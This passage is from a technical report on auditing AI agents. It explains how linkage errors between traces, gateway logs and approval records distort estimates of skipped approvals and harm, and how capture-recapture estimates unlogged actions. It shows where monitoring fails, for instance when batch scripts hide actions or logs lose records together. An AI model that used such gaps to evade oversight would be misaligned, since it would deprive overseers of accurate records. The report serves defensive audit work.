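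The second model seems to skip approvals twice as often as the first. A significance test would not reveal the problem, because the gap is about 26 times its standard error, and more data would only make the auditor more confident in the gap. Epidemiologists call this kind of error "differential" because its rate differs between the groups.

Unequal linkage errors can also make the worse model look better. If the first model's true rate were 2%, it would skip approvals twice as often as the second, but its rate would appear as 2.78%, compared with 3.87% for the second. Equal errors would keep the models in the right order but understate the ratio between them. If the auditor missed 3% for both, true rates of 1% and 2% would appear as 3.87% and 4.74%, a ratio of only 1.2 instead of 2.

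There are several plausible reasons why the error rates would differ:

- **Different products.** *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (2026) describes an agent that helped a financial institution check its customers' identities. Its tool-call logs were good enough for debugging, but auditors couldn't reliably link them to the customer's case. The fix required every tool to accept and pass on a case number, so tools had to be updated one by one. If one model had worked mostly with updated tools and another with old ones, their links would have differed in quality.
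- **Different log formats.** In the systems that *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) surveys, some logs keep identifiers that follow a delegated task across agents and tools, while others connect events within a single trace. Only some record information about permissions.
- **Speed.** A faster model makes more similar calls within any time window, so it can get worse links simply because it is faster.
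- **Parallel calls.** A model that sends many calls at once creates the same problem in bursts, even if its average speed is no higher.

Nobody seems to have measured how much linkage error differs between models in real agent logs, so these causes are only plausible.

Safeguards are especially hard to compare because they often change the records. Suppose a reviewer prevents a fifth of incidents, cutting the harm rate from 2% to 1.6%, and also attaches a ticket number to every call. The auditor can then link 95% of the harm reports for reviewed calls but only 70% of those for other calls. Even with no false links, the audit would find a harm rate of 1.52% with the reviewer and 1.4% without, so the reviewer would appear to increase harm slightly because the ticket numbers make harm easier to trace.

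The auditor can correct each group's rate separately, but this requires a separate error rate for each group. Using a pooled error rate widens the false gap. If the auditor assumes that 2% of approved calls fail to link for both of the identical models above, the corrected rates are −0.1% and 2.1%, and the gap grows from 1.98 points to 2.25. Running both models in the same product during the same weeks would remove some of the causes of unequal error, but not differences in the models' speed or use of parallel calls.

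### Evidence from health and social research

*The Impact of Data Linkage Errors on Health and Social Research* (Monchka, Gedara and colleagues, 2026) is the best overview of how often these errors matter. It covers 13 studies. The reviewers found 228 articles in Embase, a database of biomedical literature, read 47 in full and included the seven that met their criteria. They added two studies from reference lists and four by searching by hand.

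Eleven of the 13 studies reported that linkage errors had a considerable impact on their findings. Five of these concerned hazard ratios (which compare how quickly an event happens in two groups), two concerned odds ratios, and four concerned rates or other ratios. False links made estimated effects smaller. Missed links made estimates less precise and distorted the sample by excluding some groups of people more than others.

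The 85% figure comes from only 13 studies, and researchers are more likely to study linkage errors where they expect trouble, so we can't assume it holds for all linked studies. But Monchka and colleagues show that the problem occurs in real data and across different statistical methods. Their review covers people's records rather than agent logs.

In *Impact of linkage quality on inferences drawn from analyses*, Rentsch, Reniers and colleagues (2018) studied people in rural Tanzania who had tested positive for HIV. They compared how quickly people registered for care depending on whether they had tested positive in a survey or at a clinic. Staff had already linked the records interactively at the point of contact, which gave the researchers a reliable set of 444 people. The researchers linked the same records again with automated software and compared the results.

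With the reliable links, the hazard ratio between the two groups was 6.42. With a low threshold, the software correctly linked 276 people, but only 62% of its links were right, and the hazard ratio fell to 4.99. With a high threshold, 96% of the links were right, but the software found only 43 of the 444 people. The loss of precision corresponded closely to the number of missed links.

Although 38% of the links were wrong, the logarithm of the hazard ratio fell by only about 14%. Random false links might have produced a larger fall, but these weren't random, and the simple rule for straight lines doesn't apply exactly to hazard ratios. At the low threshold, the false links involved more people who had tested at a clinic and fewer who registered for care. The share of false links was therefore a poor guide to the size of the bias, though the bias was in the expected direction.

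### Correcting a file that is already linked

An auditor with the original logs can repeat the analysis over several plausible linkages. But sometimes a vendor or another department links the records, and the auditor receives only the linked file. The auditor can then correct for false links in two main ways.

The first uses a known share of false links. In the reviewer example, the auditor knows that 20% of the links are random and that the overall harm rate is 2.5%. Subtracting 0.2 × 2.5% from each observed rate and dividing by 0.8 gives back 4% and 1%. The result depends on the assumed share:

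| Assumed share of false links | Without a reviewer | With a reviewer | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.7% | 1.3% | 2.8 |
| 10% | 3.8% | 1.2% | 3.3 |
| 20% (correct) | 4.0% | 1.0% | 4.0 |
| 30% | 4.2% | 0.8% | 5.4 |

In a regression, the auditor can replace each session's x with its expected value under the linkage error, which is λ times its own x plus (1 − λ) times the average of the others. The new values are less spread out by the same factor that flattened the line, so the estimated slope is correct again. When Di Consiglio and Tuoto applied corrections of this kind, the slope rose from 4.87 to 4.96, close to the 4.98 under perfect linkage. They used the true error rates, which an auditor would have to estimate. The correction did not account for missed links. When they linked on full names as well, almost no links were false, but the software missed 6% of the matches and the slope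 was still slightly too low at 4.96.

The second approach treats each link as possibly false and doesn't need a known error rate. Slawski, West and colleagues (2023), in *A General Framework for Regression with Mismatched Data Based on Mixture Modeling*, assume that the linked file mixes correct pairs, in which y follows the regression line, with false pairs, in which y is unrelated to x and resembles a random value from the file. An algorithm starts with a rough line and uses each pair's distance from it to calculate how likely the pair is to be false. It then refits the line, giving less weight to pairs that are more likely to be false, and repeats both steps until the results stop changing much. The algorithm can also use match scores if the file includes them.

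False links are easy to spot in quantities such as cost, because a long session linked to a tiny cost stands out, but they are hard to spot when harm is recorded only as yes or no. Observed harm rates of 3.7% and 1.3% could come from true rates of 4% and 1% with 20% false links, or from perfect links with true rates equal to the observed ones. The auditor needs other evidence to tell which is the case. Match scores can help if the best-scoring links are known to be correct, because false links should then make the difference between the groups shrink as the scores get worse.

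### When the corrections fail

Slawski and colleagues assume that whether a link is correct is unrelated to the variables under study. Kamat and Gutman (2024), in *Analysis of Linked Files*, describe the related idea of strongly non-informative linkage, in which only the fields used for matching give information about which records belong together. In an agent audit, the variables under study are often those same matching fields. For example, an auditor may link a call by its time and type and then ask whether harm depends on either one.

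Bukke and Slawski (2025), in *Relaxing the Assumption of Strongly Non-Informative Linkage Error in Secondary Regression Analysis*, simulated data in which about 30% of links were false and false links were more common at low values of x. Without correction, the 95% confidence interval for the slope never contained the true value in 1,000 simulations. With the standard mixture model, it contained the true value 68% of the time. The mixture model fell short because the falsely linked values of y no longer looked like random values from the whole file. Their new method estimates what those values should look like from the records most likely to have false links, and its interval contained the true slope 98% of the time.

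The new method did less well on real data. Bukke and Slawski took an Italian survey of household income in which the correct links were known, shuffled some of the records, and estimated how people's income in 2010 depended on their income in 2008.

| False links | Slope with correct links | No correction | Standard mixture model | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
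| 15% | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| 30% | 0.81 | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| 50% | 0.81 | 0.12 | 0.90 | 0.76 |

With 5% or 15% false links, the uncorrected estimate was more accurate than either corrected one, probably because some people's incomes really had changed a lot and the models treated these unusual but correct pairs as false links. Limiting the standard model to at most 5% false links lowered its estimate from 0.89 to 0.82. An agent audit faces the same risk, because a rare and serious incident also looks like an outlier. In the reviewer example, a mixture model with exactly the right parameters would give each harmful reviewed call a 38% chance of being a false link.

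Computing time may also be a problem. The new method took up to a few minutes on 1,000 records in one set of simulations. The computation it needs grows with the square of the number of records, so a file of 100,000 calls would need about 10,000 times as much.

Both methods fail if the chance of a false link depends on the outcome. Bukke and Slawski argue that the true relationship among falsely linked records then seems impossible to recover without further assumptions, even if the analyst knows which links are false. This could realistically happen with agents. If a harmful action often involves retries or a burst of calls, harmful calls will be linked less accurately than harmless ones for reasons that x doesn't capture.

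Robach, Hof and colleagues (2026) prove in *Causal Record Linkage* that, under certain assumptions, false links shrink an estimated effect by the share of links that are false, as in the reviewer example. A stricter threshold leaves fewer false links to correct, but they show that using one can also go wrong, because it keeps mainly records with distinctive details, and the effect among those records may be different.

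They demonstrated this with data from an American study of women's health, using the known identifiers to check the links. Among the correctly linked women, starting physical activity lowered the level of a hormone by about 18 units. At a moderately strict threshold, about 10% of the links were false, and the better estimates were close to that figure. At the strictest threshold, the estimate was an increase of 15 units. In an agent audit, a strict threshold would favor refunds of unusual amounts made at quiet times. If a reviewer catches more mistakes in unusual refunds, the audit would overstate how well the reviewer works on ordinary ones.

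Robach and colleagues suggest trying a range of thresholds and stopping where the linked records begin to look different from the full file. The analyst can then model how the outcome depends on the records' characteristics and apply the model to everyone in the original file. In their simulation, the average error was between 0.1 and 0.2 with this method, compared with between 1.3 and 2.0 for a simple difference in means. The method corrects only for the linked records being an unusual sample, so the remaining false links still bias the result.

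### False links in the variables used for adjustment

The examples so far used links to find out whether a call was harmful or whether it had a reviewer. An audit may already have both in one log and need links only for background information, such as how difficult the task was. Companies often send difficult tasks to a reviewer, and difficult tasks cause more harm anyway, so a fair comparison of reviewed and unreviewed calls has to adjust for difficulty.

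Suppose half of all tasks are easy and half are hard. Without a reviewer, 1% of easy tasks and 9% of hard tasks lead to harm. A reviewer halves both rates. If the auditor knows the difficulty of every task and gives easy and hard tasks equal weight, the audit correctly finds 5% harm without a reviewer and 2.5% with one. But suppose false links give 20% of the tasks the difficulty of a random task.

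| Which tasks had a reviewer | Adjusted harm without a reviewer | Adjusted harm with a reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Any, with correct links | 5.0% | 2.5% |
| 90% of hard tasks and 10% of easy ones, with 20% false links | 3.0% | 3.5% |
| 10% of hard tasks and 90% of easy ones, with 20% false links | 7.0% | 1.5% |

In the second row, a reviewer who prevents half of all harm appears to cause harm. In the third, the same reviewer appears to prevent more than three quarters of it. The false links are completely random in both cases, but they keep the auditor from fully adjusting for task difficulty, so part of the original difference between easy and hard tasks remains.

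*Causal Secondary Analysis of Linked Data in the Presence of Mismatch Error* (Slawski, 2025) derives a general result for how random false links bias the estimated effect of a treatment (here, the reviewer) when a standard estimator weights cases by their probability of treatment. If only the outcome comes from another file, the estimated effect shrinks in proportion to the share of false links. If the treatment or the background variables come from another file, the bias depends on the data and may not be a simple shrinkage. When only the background variables come from another file, the bias disappears if every case has the same probability of treatment.

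Companies can avoid this problem by choosing at random which calls get a reviewer and recording the reviewer and any harm in the same log. They can then simply compare harm in reviewed and unreviewed calls, without linked information about difficulty.

When random assignment isn't possible, a correction may still work. Slawski simulated a true effect of 3 with about a third of the links false. Treating all links as correct gave errors between 0.28 and 2.61, depending on the method and on which variables came from which file. Using only the correct links gave an error of 0.48, because those cases were not typical. A mixture model reduced the error to 0.03 or less, but only when its assumptions about the outcome were right. In a second simulation with the wrong outcome model, the corrected estimates were off by 6% to 14%.

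Checking a random sample of 1,000 of the 10,000 links by hand gave nearly unbiased estimates, even with the wrong outcome model. But these estimates varied more than five times as much as the best estimates from the full file. In a smaller case study with real data on smoking and weight gain, checking 10% of the links gave results that were too variable to be useful.

### Whether linkage error makes an audit conservative

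Random false links shrink differences, so if the error rates are the same in both groups and the links supply only the outcome, an auditor can reasonably treat any difference the audit finds as real and probably larger than it appears. When these conditions don't hold, linkage error can create a difference, as it did between the two identical models, or exaggerate one, as it did when false links in task difficulty more than doubled the apparent benefit of a reviewer.

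Even when the argument holds, a smaller difference is cautious when a company wants to show that a safeguard works, but not when it wants to show that a new model is no more dangerous than the old one, because shrinking the difference makes the new model look safer. Suppose the company will release the new model if its harm rate is at most one percentage point higher than the old model's, and the true difference is 1.2 points. With 20% random false links, the measured difference will be about 0.96 points, and the model will pass.

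Attenuation also makes real differences harder to detect. To have the same chance of detecting a difference that has shrunk by 20%, an auditor needs about 56% more calls. If the auditor doesn't allow for this, a result of "no significant difference" is more likely to mean that the audit missed a real difference.

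## Estimating the actions that no log recorded

Linkage can't recover an action that is missing from every log, but the overlap between incomplete logs can help an auditor estimate how many such actions there were. The method is called capture-recapture because biologists use it to count animals. They mark the animals they catch, release them, and see how many marked ones are in a second catch. The US Census Bureau has used a two-list version since 1950 to estimate how many people its census missed, according to *Dual system estimation of census undercount in the presence of matching error* (1994).

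### Two incomplete logs

Suppose agents took N state-changing actions. The trace contains n₁ of them, the gateway log contains n₂, and m are in both. If the gateway log was equally likely to record an action whether or not the trace did, it contains the same share of the trace's actions as of all actions:

m / n₁ = n₂ / N

and so

N = n₁n₂ / m

For example, suppose an agent took 100 actions, with 80 in the trace, 60 in the gateway log and 48 in both. The gateway log contains 48 of the trace's 80 actions, or 60%, so the auditor infers that it contains 60% of all actions. Since it has 60 records, the estimated total is 100. The two logs together contain 80 + 60 − 48 = 92 distinct actions, so 8 are in neither.

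An auditor can make the same estimate for harmful actions alone. If two logs each contain 20 harmful actions and share 16, the estimate is 25, one more than the 24 distinct actions in the logs. With numbers this small, one missed link raises the estimate to almost 27.

### How linkage errors change the estimate

Linkage errors change only m, the number of links between the two logs, and not the log lengths n₁ and n₂, as Zult, de Wolf and colleagues (2021) point out in *A General Framework for Multiple-Recapture Estimation that Incorporates Linkage Error Correction*. A missed link lowers m and raises the estimate, while a false link between two records that have no true partner does the opposite.

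| | Links | Distinct actions the auditor counts | Estimated actions in neither log | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct links | 48 | 92 | 8 | 100 |
| 10% of links missed | 43.2 | 96.8 | 14.3 | 111 |
| Five false links added | 53 | 87 | 3.6 | 91 |

The estimated total is off by about 10% in the last two rows, but the estimated number of unrecorded actions, which the auditor wanted to know, is off by far more. Missed links nearly double it, while false links reduce it by more than half. False links also lower the estimated total to 91, which is less than the 92 actions that the logs actually contain.

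Missed links also inflate the count of distinct actions, because each one makes a single action look like two. Zult and colleagues warn that this count can exceed the true total. An auditor who skips the estimate and reports "at least 97 actions" would be wrong if the logs recorded only 92 distinct actions and, say, 94 took place.

More data reduces the random error but not the bias from missed links. *Naive linkage error corrected dual system estimation* (Račinskij, 2020) gives a formula for the random error with perfect links. In this example, the standard error is about 4 for 100 actions and about 41 for 10,000, so it falls from 4% of the total to 0.4%. Missing 10% of the links inflates the estimated total by 11% in both cases. For the 2000 US census, *Evaluation of Matching Error* found that matching errors had inflated the national estimate by 483,938 people, with a standard error of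 92,877, even though matching had improved since 1990.

As with the unapproved-action rate, errors can cancel, because the estimate depends on the number of links, not on which records they join. Zult and colleagues give an example in which only one of five links is correct, yet the estimate is unaffected. An accurate estimate of the total is therefore no evidence that the links are accurate enough for the unapproved-action rate.

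False links do more damage when the logs are less complete. If the trace contained only 40 of the 100 actions and the gateway log only 30, the true overlap would be 12, and five false links would lower the estimate from 100 to 71. *Impact of linkage errors and erroneous captures*, a sensitivity analysis from Statistics Netherlands, similarly found that the estimate was robust to linkage error for a nationality group where one register covered most of the other, but not for a group with low coverage.

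If the auditor checks a sample of records by hand, Račinskij's correction is simple:

corrected m = observed m + missed links − false links

In his simulations, checking 10% or 20% of the first list by hand removed nearly all the bias. But the standard error was about two to five times as large as with perfect linkage, because sampling adds random error. Dasylva, Goussanou and Nambeu (2024), in *Models of linkage error for capture-recapture estimation without clerical reviews*, avoid the hand check by modeling how many links each record receives. Their method doesn't work with a rule that limits each record to one link.

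Correcting for only one kind of linkage error can make the estimate worse. Di Consiglio and Tuoto (2018), in *Population Size Estimation and Linkage Errors*, repeatedly linked three lists drawn from a fictitious population of 1,000 people. The uncorrected estimate was 3.2% too low on average. Correcting for missed links alone made it 6.7% too low, because the missed links had partly offset the effect of the false ones. Correcting for both left it 1.7% too low, compared with 1.1% for perfect links. These corrections used the true error rates, and they stopped helping when the researchers overstated the rate of one kind of error and understated the other.

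### Independent logs and what a third log adds

Besides perfect linkage, Račinskij lists four assumptions behind the two-list estimate. For agent logs, this means that both logs must cover the same set of actions, and neither may contain duplicates or records of anything else. One log's chance of recording an action must also not depend on whether the other recorded it, and at least one log must be equally likely to record every action.

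Independence is often doubtful for agent logs. If the trace and the gateway log pass through the same relay, one outage removes the same actions from both. In the extreme case, all 60 actions in the gateway log are among the trace's 80. Then m is 60, the estimate is 80, and the auditor concludes that the trace is complete when it lacks 20 actions. False links also lower the estimate, and the auditor can't tell from the counts whether false links or dependence between the logs is responsible.

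The trace and the gateway log tend to lose the same actions, so a third source, such as the end state of the environment, can help. For example, if there were 200 actions, the end state might still contain a row for 100 of them.

| | In the end state | Not in the end state |
|---|---|---|
| In the trace and the gateway log | 60 | 60 |
| In the trace only | 10 | 10 |
| In the gateway log only | 10 | 10 |
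| In neither | 20 | unknown |

The trace and the gateway log alone give an estimate of 140 × 140 / 120, or 163. But the auditor can measure the association between the two logs among the actions in the end state. The odds ratio there is (60 × 20) / (10 × 10) = 12, whereas it would be 1 if the logs were independent. If the odds ratio is also 12 among the other actions, the unknown cell is 12 × (10 × 10) / 60 = 20, and the total is 200, which is correct.

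*Population Size Estimation with Many Lists and Heterogeneity* (2024) explains that the usual model for three lists assumes that these two odds ratios are equal, rather than assuming independence. That is a weaker assumption, but the auditor still can't test it. If the odds ratio outside the end state were 24, there would be 40 unrecorded actions, and the seven known counts would be the same. Aleshin-Guendel, Sadinle and Wakefield (2021) prove in *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation* that models that fit the data equally well can give arbitrarily different totals. The analyst therefore has to justify the assumption from knowledge of how the lists were made. If no assumption is plausible, the three advise against estimating the total.

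A third log doesn't protect against linkage errors either. If the auditor fails to link 10% of the end-state rows that have a partner in the other logs, the estimate rises from 200 to 222, the same 11% error as with two logs.

### Theodoro's tests of linkage

Theodoro tested capture-recapture on agent logs in five studies, each with its method and pass mark fixed in advance. In the first four, an agent running on DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash model worked through queues of tickets in two environments. One was a back office handling customers and orders, and the other dealt with computing infrastructure. The three logs were the trace, the gateway log and the end state, which here included outgoing mail. A separate ledger counted every action, so the true total was known.

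These logs were complete, so Theodoro simulated gaps in them. He resampled the recorded sessions, deleted log lines at random, and estimated the total with a three-log model that allowed pairs of logs to depend on each other. He repeated this many times and counted how often the 95% interval contained the true total. A sound method's interval should contain it about 95% of the time, and the pass mark was 90%.

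| Environment | Linked by what each action did | Linked by call identifier where there was one | Linked exactly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Back office | 89.3% | 94.6% | 94.8% |
| Infrastructure | 40.1% | 85.9% | 94.6% |

The exact links used the ledger's own numbers, which no real auditor would have. Within each row, the actions and the kind of loss were the same, so the differences come from the linkage.

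The figures in the first column are low because different actions can have the same effect. Suppose an agent restarts the same server twice, and the trace loses the first restart while the gateway log loses the second. An auditor who matches records by their effect will link the two remaining records and count one action recorded in both logs, instead of two actions recorded in one log each. This false overlap then appears in the model as dependence between the logs.

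The call identifier linked the trace to the gateway log but not to the end-state rows, so Theodoro still had to match those rows by effect. This hardly mattered in the back office, presumably because fewer actions there had identical effects. In the infrastructure environment, the remaining false links kept the interval below the pass mark.

The back-office result was also a near miss that Theodoro could easily have reported as a success. The planned test, which used one random seed, gave 94%, but the figure fell to 89.3% when he repeated the test with 30 new seeds.

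Exact identifiers don't help if a log contains the same line twice. When Theodoro duplicated 5% of the lines in all three logs, the interval contained the true total only 9.4% of the time. Duplicates can cause this by inflating the estimate. In the two-log example, if 5% of the lines in each log are duplicated and the auditor treats each copy as a separate action with no match in the other log, the logs contain 84 and 63 records with 48 links, and the estimate rises from 100 to 110. An auditor has to separate duplicate records from repeated actions before making any estimate.

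### Actions hidden inside batches

In the third study, the agent could also use a batch tool, which ran a script of many operations in a single call. Of the 1,283 actions, 86% went through this tool, compared with the 5% to 30% Theodoro had predicted. The trace and the gateway log each recorded a batch call as one call with the text of the script, and he deliberately left the scripts unparsed. Only the end state could therefore contain a separate record of most actions.

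The interval contained the true total 75.9% of the time, compared with 94.6% for sessions recorded without the batch tool. It was also wider, averaging 334 actions instead of 39. With a second model, Qwen3.8 Flash, 97% of the actions went through the batch tool. The interval then contained the true total only 20% of the time, despite an average width of almost 4,800 actions.

When Theodoro gave the trace and the gateway log one record per scripted action, the figure for the first model returned to 94.9%. A real auditor could try to get such records by parsing the scripts, but the records help only if the log doesn't lose a whole script at once. In the fourth study, he parsed the scripts and then deleted all the lines from a script together. The interval contained the true total 46.9% of the time, compared with 95.2% when he deleted the same kind of lines one by one.

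### Loss that is not random

After seeing the planned results, Theodoro also tried other patterns of loss, this time with exact links. In the most worrying pattern, the other logs were more likely to lose actions that leave no row in the end state, such as a change that the agent later undoes. When they lost these actions 10% more often than the rest, the interval contained the true total 64.7% of the time. When they lost them 20% more often, it contained the true total only 18.7% of the time, though the interval was barely wider than before.

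The figure rose again as the loss became still more uneven, reaching 90.7% at 80% more. The intervals contained the true total only because they were wide enough to contain almost any plausible total. Their average width was about 1,900 actions, compared with 39 when the loss was even.

Loss in blocks was easier to handle. When Theodoro deleted 12 consecutive actions at a time, the back-office interval contained the true total about 56% of the time. It was too narrow because the ordinary calculation assumes that records disappear independently. Widening the interval according to how much the losses varied between sessions raised its coverage to 95.2%, but made it 2.5 to 3 times as wide. The wider interval still failed when a bad session raised the loss rate in all three logs at once.

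### A live test with real losses

The fifth study used real losses rather than having code delete records on purpose. Theodoro recorded 216 sessions from two models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3, and replayed them through working logging software. Two programs sent the tool calls, one through a gateway and the other directly to the tools. Each call could leave a record in the sender's trace and in the receiver's access log. The traces and access logs passed through separate relays. In the main condition, Theodoro shut both relays down at the same moment and restarted them 15 to 45 seconds later.

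Each run lasted about two minutes and contained 316 to 353 actions. On average, the traces missed 19% of the actions, the access logs missed 30%, and about 23 actions per run were missing from every log and from the end state.

Because the traces and access logs failed together, Theodoro combined them into one list and used the end state as the other:

N = (actions in the trace or access log) × (actions in the end state) / (actions in both lists)

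This is the two-log formula again, with an interval that allows for loss in blocks.

The interval contained the true total in 269 of 277 runs, or 97%. Theodoro planned 300 runs but excluded 23 for breaking his rules on timing and completeness. Counting those as failures gives 269 of 300, or 89.7%, which is too close to 90% to show that the method passed. The exclusions look harmless, since most of those runs happened when the laptop running the experiment went to sleep or was on battery. Of the 23 excluded runs, 20 left complete records, and the interval contained the true total in 19 of them. Theodoro checked the excluded runs only after seeing the main result.

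The median error was 3.9 actions, compared with 22 for counting the distinct actions in all the logs. In 223 of the 277 runs, the estimate was also closer than one based on gaps in the request numbers. The intervals were less useful for an auditor who wants to know how many actions are missing, because their median width was 32 actions, more than the average number missing.

Without the end state, the method had only the traces and access logs to work from. Its interval contained the true total in only 10 of the 277 runs, and its estimates were 54 actions too low on average. Both logs had lost the same actions in the same outages, so their large overlap made them look nearly complete.

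Linking records without trusting any identifier gave the same 269 successes. Theodoro explains that few actions in these sessions were alike, so matching them by effect rarely went wrong. This result is compatible with the first two studies, but an auditor needs to know how often actions repeat before relying on such links. A company whose agents issue hundreds of identical $10 refunds probably resembles the infrastructure environment more than the live test.

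A little algebra shows why the estimate worked here and when it wouldn't. Suppose the traces and access logs both lost L actions. The end state contains a share s of those and a share r of all the others. The error in the estimated total is then

L × (s − r) / r

Over all 277 runs, s was 59.6% and r was 60.4%, so the errors were small on average. This was partly because Theodoro spread the session starts over 100 seconds, so each outage hit some sessions early and others late. The timing mattered because the end state contained 81% of the actions from the last fifth of a session but only 44% of those from the first fifth, which later work often overwrote. If all sessions had started together and the outage had removed exactly the first fifth of each, the estimate would have been too low by about a third of the number of lost actions.

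### Why the output gives no warning

None of these failures produces a reliable warning. In 99.5% of the trials in the batch study, the model indicated that some actions were missing, but it also did so in every trial without the batch tool, where the estimate was sound. When actions that the end state couldn't show were lost a fifth more often, the interval was wrong four times out of five but looked almost the same. An auditor can see from a wide interval that the estimate is imprecise, but false links or logs that fail together can make a narrow interval wrong.

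Repeating a run won't reveal missing records if the same ones go missing each time. In *DFAH-Bench*, Khatchadourian (2026) ran two models three times on each of eight small accounting tasks, and the recorded steps agreed perfectly across repeats. They still agreed perfectly after he deleted the first tool call, or all of them, from each run's record. Comparing the damaged records with a second record, made when each tool finished, exposed the omission in all 48 runs.

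An auditor can at least show how much the estimate depends on assuming that the logs are independent. In the two-log example, the number of unrecorded actions is 8 times the odds ratio between the logs, so odds ratios from 1 to 2 give totals from 100 to 108. Theodoro tried this on the live runs after seeing the results. Allowing odds ratios from 1 to 1.5 gave intervals that contained the true total in 271 of 277 runs, with an average width of 40 actions instead of 33. But the auditor has to choose the range from knowledge of the system, because it can't be estimated from the logs.

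### Six conditions for using the estimate

Theodoro concludes that an auditor should check the design of the deployment rather than the estimate, and gives six conditions:

1. **No usable counter exists.** If one trusted counter numbers every action, its last number is the total and no estimate is needed.
2. **The links are exact.** Software outside the model's control should write the identifiers. Matching by effect was good enough only where few actions were alike.
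3. **At least two logs itemize every route an action can take.** They also must not lose a whole batch at once.
4. **One log is of a different kind.** The end state played this role in the live test, because a relay outage could not remove anything from it.
5. **The different log is equally likely to contain the actions that the others lost together.** In the formula above, s must equal r.
6. **The interval allows for loss in blocks.** Otherwise it is too narrow when an outage removes many records in a row.

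Many of the audits this report covers don't meet the second condition, because their logs share no identifier. Their auditors would need evidence that similar actions are rare, or a measured error rate with which to correct the overlap. The fifth condition is probably the hardest to check, because the actions needed to check it have the fewest records. Theodoro provides a tool that checks part of the list from a map of a company's logs, but it can't verify that the map is accurate or that the logs fail independently.

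The evidence for the conditions is still thin. One author ran all five studies, and the live test used a single setup in which every condition held, so it didn't test them separately. The evidence for the last two conditions comes from simulations of uneven loss and loss in blocks, which he ran after seeing the planned results. He also designed the tasks so that the end state would hide about two fifths of the actions, and he chose the estimator after a pilot on the same setup.

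The sessions were replays, so an agent couldn't retry or otherwise react when something went wrong, as a live one might. The runs also weren't fully independent, because each drew 24 sessions from a pool of 72 that it shared with up to 99 other runs in the main condition. If that overlap made the 277 runs equivalent to fewer than about 68 independent ones, the result would no longer show that the method passed the 90% mark, and Theodoro's data can't rule this out. He proposes a follow-up with sessions that no two runs share, relays that fail separately and a second setup.

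## Measuring linkage error and carrying it into the result

The corrections above depend on error rates that an auditor rarely knows in advance. For the unapproved-action rate, these are a, the share of approved calls left unlinked, and b, the share of unapproved calls linked to another call's approval. An auditor can estimate them in several ways, but most measure only one kind of error, and each relies on an assumption that can fail.

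| Method | Error it measures | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Labeled sample with true identifiers | Missed and false links | The sample is as hard to link as the other records |
| Test calls with known partners | Missed links, and false links if some tests have no partner | Test calls resemble real ones |
| Records that cannot have a partner | False links | They attract false links as often as unapproved calls do |
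| Impossible links | False links | The auditor knows what share of false links look impossible |
| Surplus links | False links | Each record has at most one true partner |
| Comparison of linked with unlinked records | Missed links | Every record should link, and few links are false |
| Agreement on an unused field | False links | The auditor knows how often false links agree by chance |

Doidge and Harron list most of these methods for medical research. The agent examples below adapt them and use invented numbers.

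### Calls with known answers

Some tools may already pass a shared identifier from the trace to the approval system. The auditor can hide that identifier, link those calls using only the fields that every tool logs, and then reveal the identifier and count the errors. This gives both a and b with little extra work.

But records with good identifiers are often the tidiest. *Assessing data linkage quality in cohort studies* mentions a study of infections in intensive care in which only two of 22 laboratories could supply identifiers good enough for a labeled sample. A laboratory that records patient numbers carefully probably records dates carefully too. The maternity sample behind the 99.1% precision quoted earlier may also have left out some hard cases. Harron and colleagues started with 83,195 births and ended with 72,817, partly because they excluded uncertain links.

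Without an identifier, people can review a sample of pairs by hand. A reviewer will notice that December 31, 1999 is one day before January 1, 2000, which a comparison of digits could miss. But a reviewer who sees only the records can't tell two identical refunds apart any better than software can. Asking the manager who gave the approval would settle the question, but that takes far longer.

The auditor can also have agents make test calls whose correct answers are known, some with an approval and some without. The approved tests measure a and the unapproved ones measure b. The study of Australian prisoners described earlier used such controls. *Assessing data linkage quality* warns that they can't measure precision, because the auditor chose how many of each kind to include. For example, with 500 tests of each kind, a = 3% and b = 10%, 50 of the 535 linked tests would have no approval,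 compared with only 100 of the 96,130 linked calls in the invented deployment.

Test calls also have to run under realistic conditions. With one similar approval a minute, a ten-minute window nearly always contains a false candidate. On a quiet night with one similar approval every ten hours, fewer than 2% of such windows contain one, so tests run then make the linkage look much more accurate than it is.

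Real calls that can't have an approval are an easier source of evidence about b. Medical researchers have linked birth records to the hospital records of women whose pregnancies did not end in a birth, so every link was an error. The invented company's 25,000 calls under a standing rule could be used the same way. The auditor would link a small sample of them together with the calls that need approval and count how many of the sample get a link. The sample should be small because, if each approval can have only one link, the calls that need approval must be able to compete for the approvals. Without them, every approval would be free and the exempt calls would get too many false links. The result can still be misleading if the exempt calls are mostly file edits and the calls that need approval are mostly refunds.

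### Adding invented records

Robach, Hof and van de Wiel (2025), in *False Discovery Estimation in Record Linkage*, turned this idea into a general procedure. They add invented records to the larger file, link the files as usual, and count the invented records that get a link. The invented records have realistic values and combinations of values but describe nothing that happened, so every link to one of them is false. If real records attract false links at the same rate, then

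false links among real records = linked invented records × (real records / invented records)

Dividing the estimated number of false links by the number of links between real records gives the share of links that are false. Suppose an auditor adds 1,200 invented records to a gateway log of 12,000, and 30 of the invented records (2.5%) link to the trace. At the same rate, the 12,000 real records should have about 300 false links. If there are 9,000 links between real records, about 3.3% of them are false.

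The procedure works with any linkage software because it uses only the software's output. Robach, Hof and van de Wiel recommend adding records equal to 10% to 20% of the larger file's size. With less than 10%, their estimates varied more, and as they added more records, the software made fewer links.

They tested the procedure with three linkage programs on Italian and American survey data, where identifiers showed which links were right. On average, the procedure's estimate of the share of false links was off by about 15% of the true value. Estimates based on the programs' own match probabilities were off by 20% to 200%. In central Italy, for example, 73% of one program's links were false. The program's own probabilities implied about 23%, while the invented records gave almost exactly the right figure. But the procedure can fail when false links are rare. In northern Italy, 7% of another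 program's links were false, and the estimate was about 17%.

The main drawback is computing time, because the auditor should repeat the procedure several times with new invented records, and linking large files can take days.

The formula also works poorly for approval logs. Suppose the auditor adds 10,000 invented calls to the hypothetical deployment, and 10% of them link, the same rate as for real calls that nobody approved. The formula then predicts 10,000 false links, or 10.4% of the total, although the true share is 2.2%. The estimate is too high because 99% of the real calls have their own approval, and a call that links to its own approval can rarely link to another. Robach and colleagues saw no effect from the number of records the files had in common, but in their full datasets fewer than 40% of the larger file's records had a match in the other file.

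The auditor can skip the formula for this audit because the share of invented calls that link is an estimate of b, as long as the invented calls resemble the unapproved ones. They might not if agents tend to skip approvals during bursts of retries.

### Impossible and surplus links

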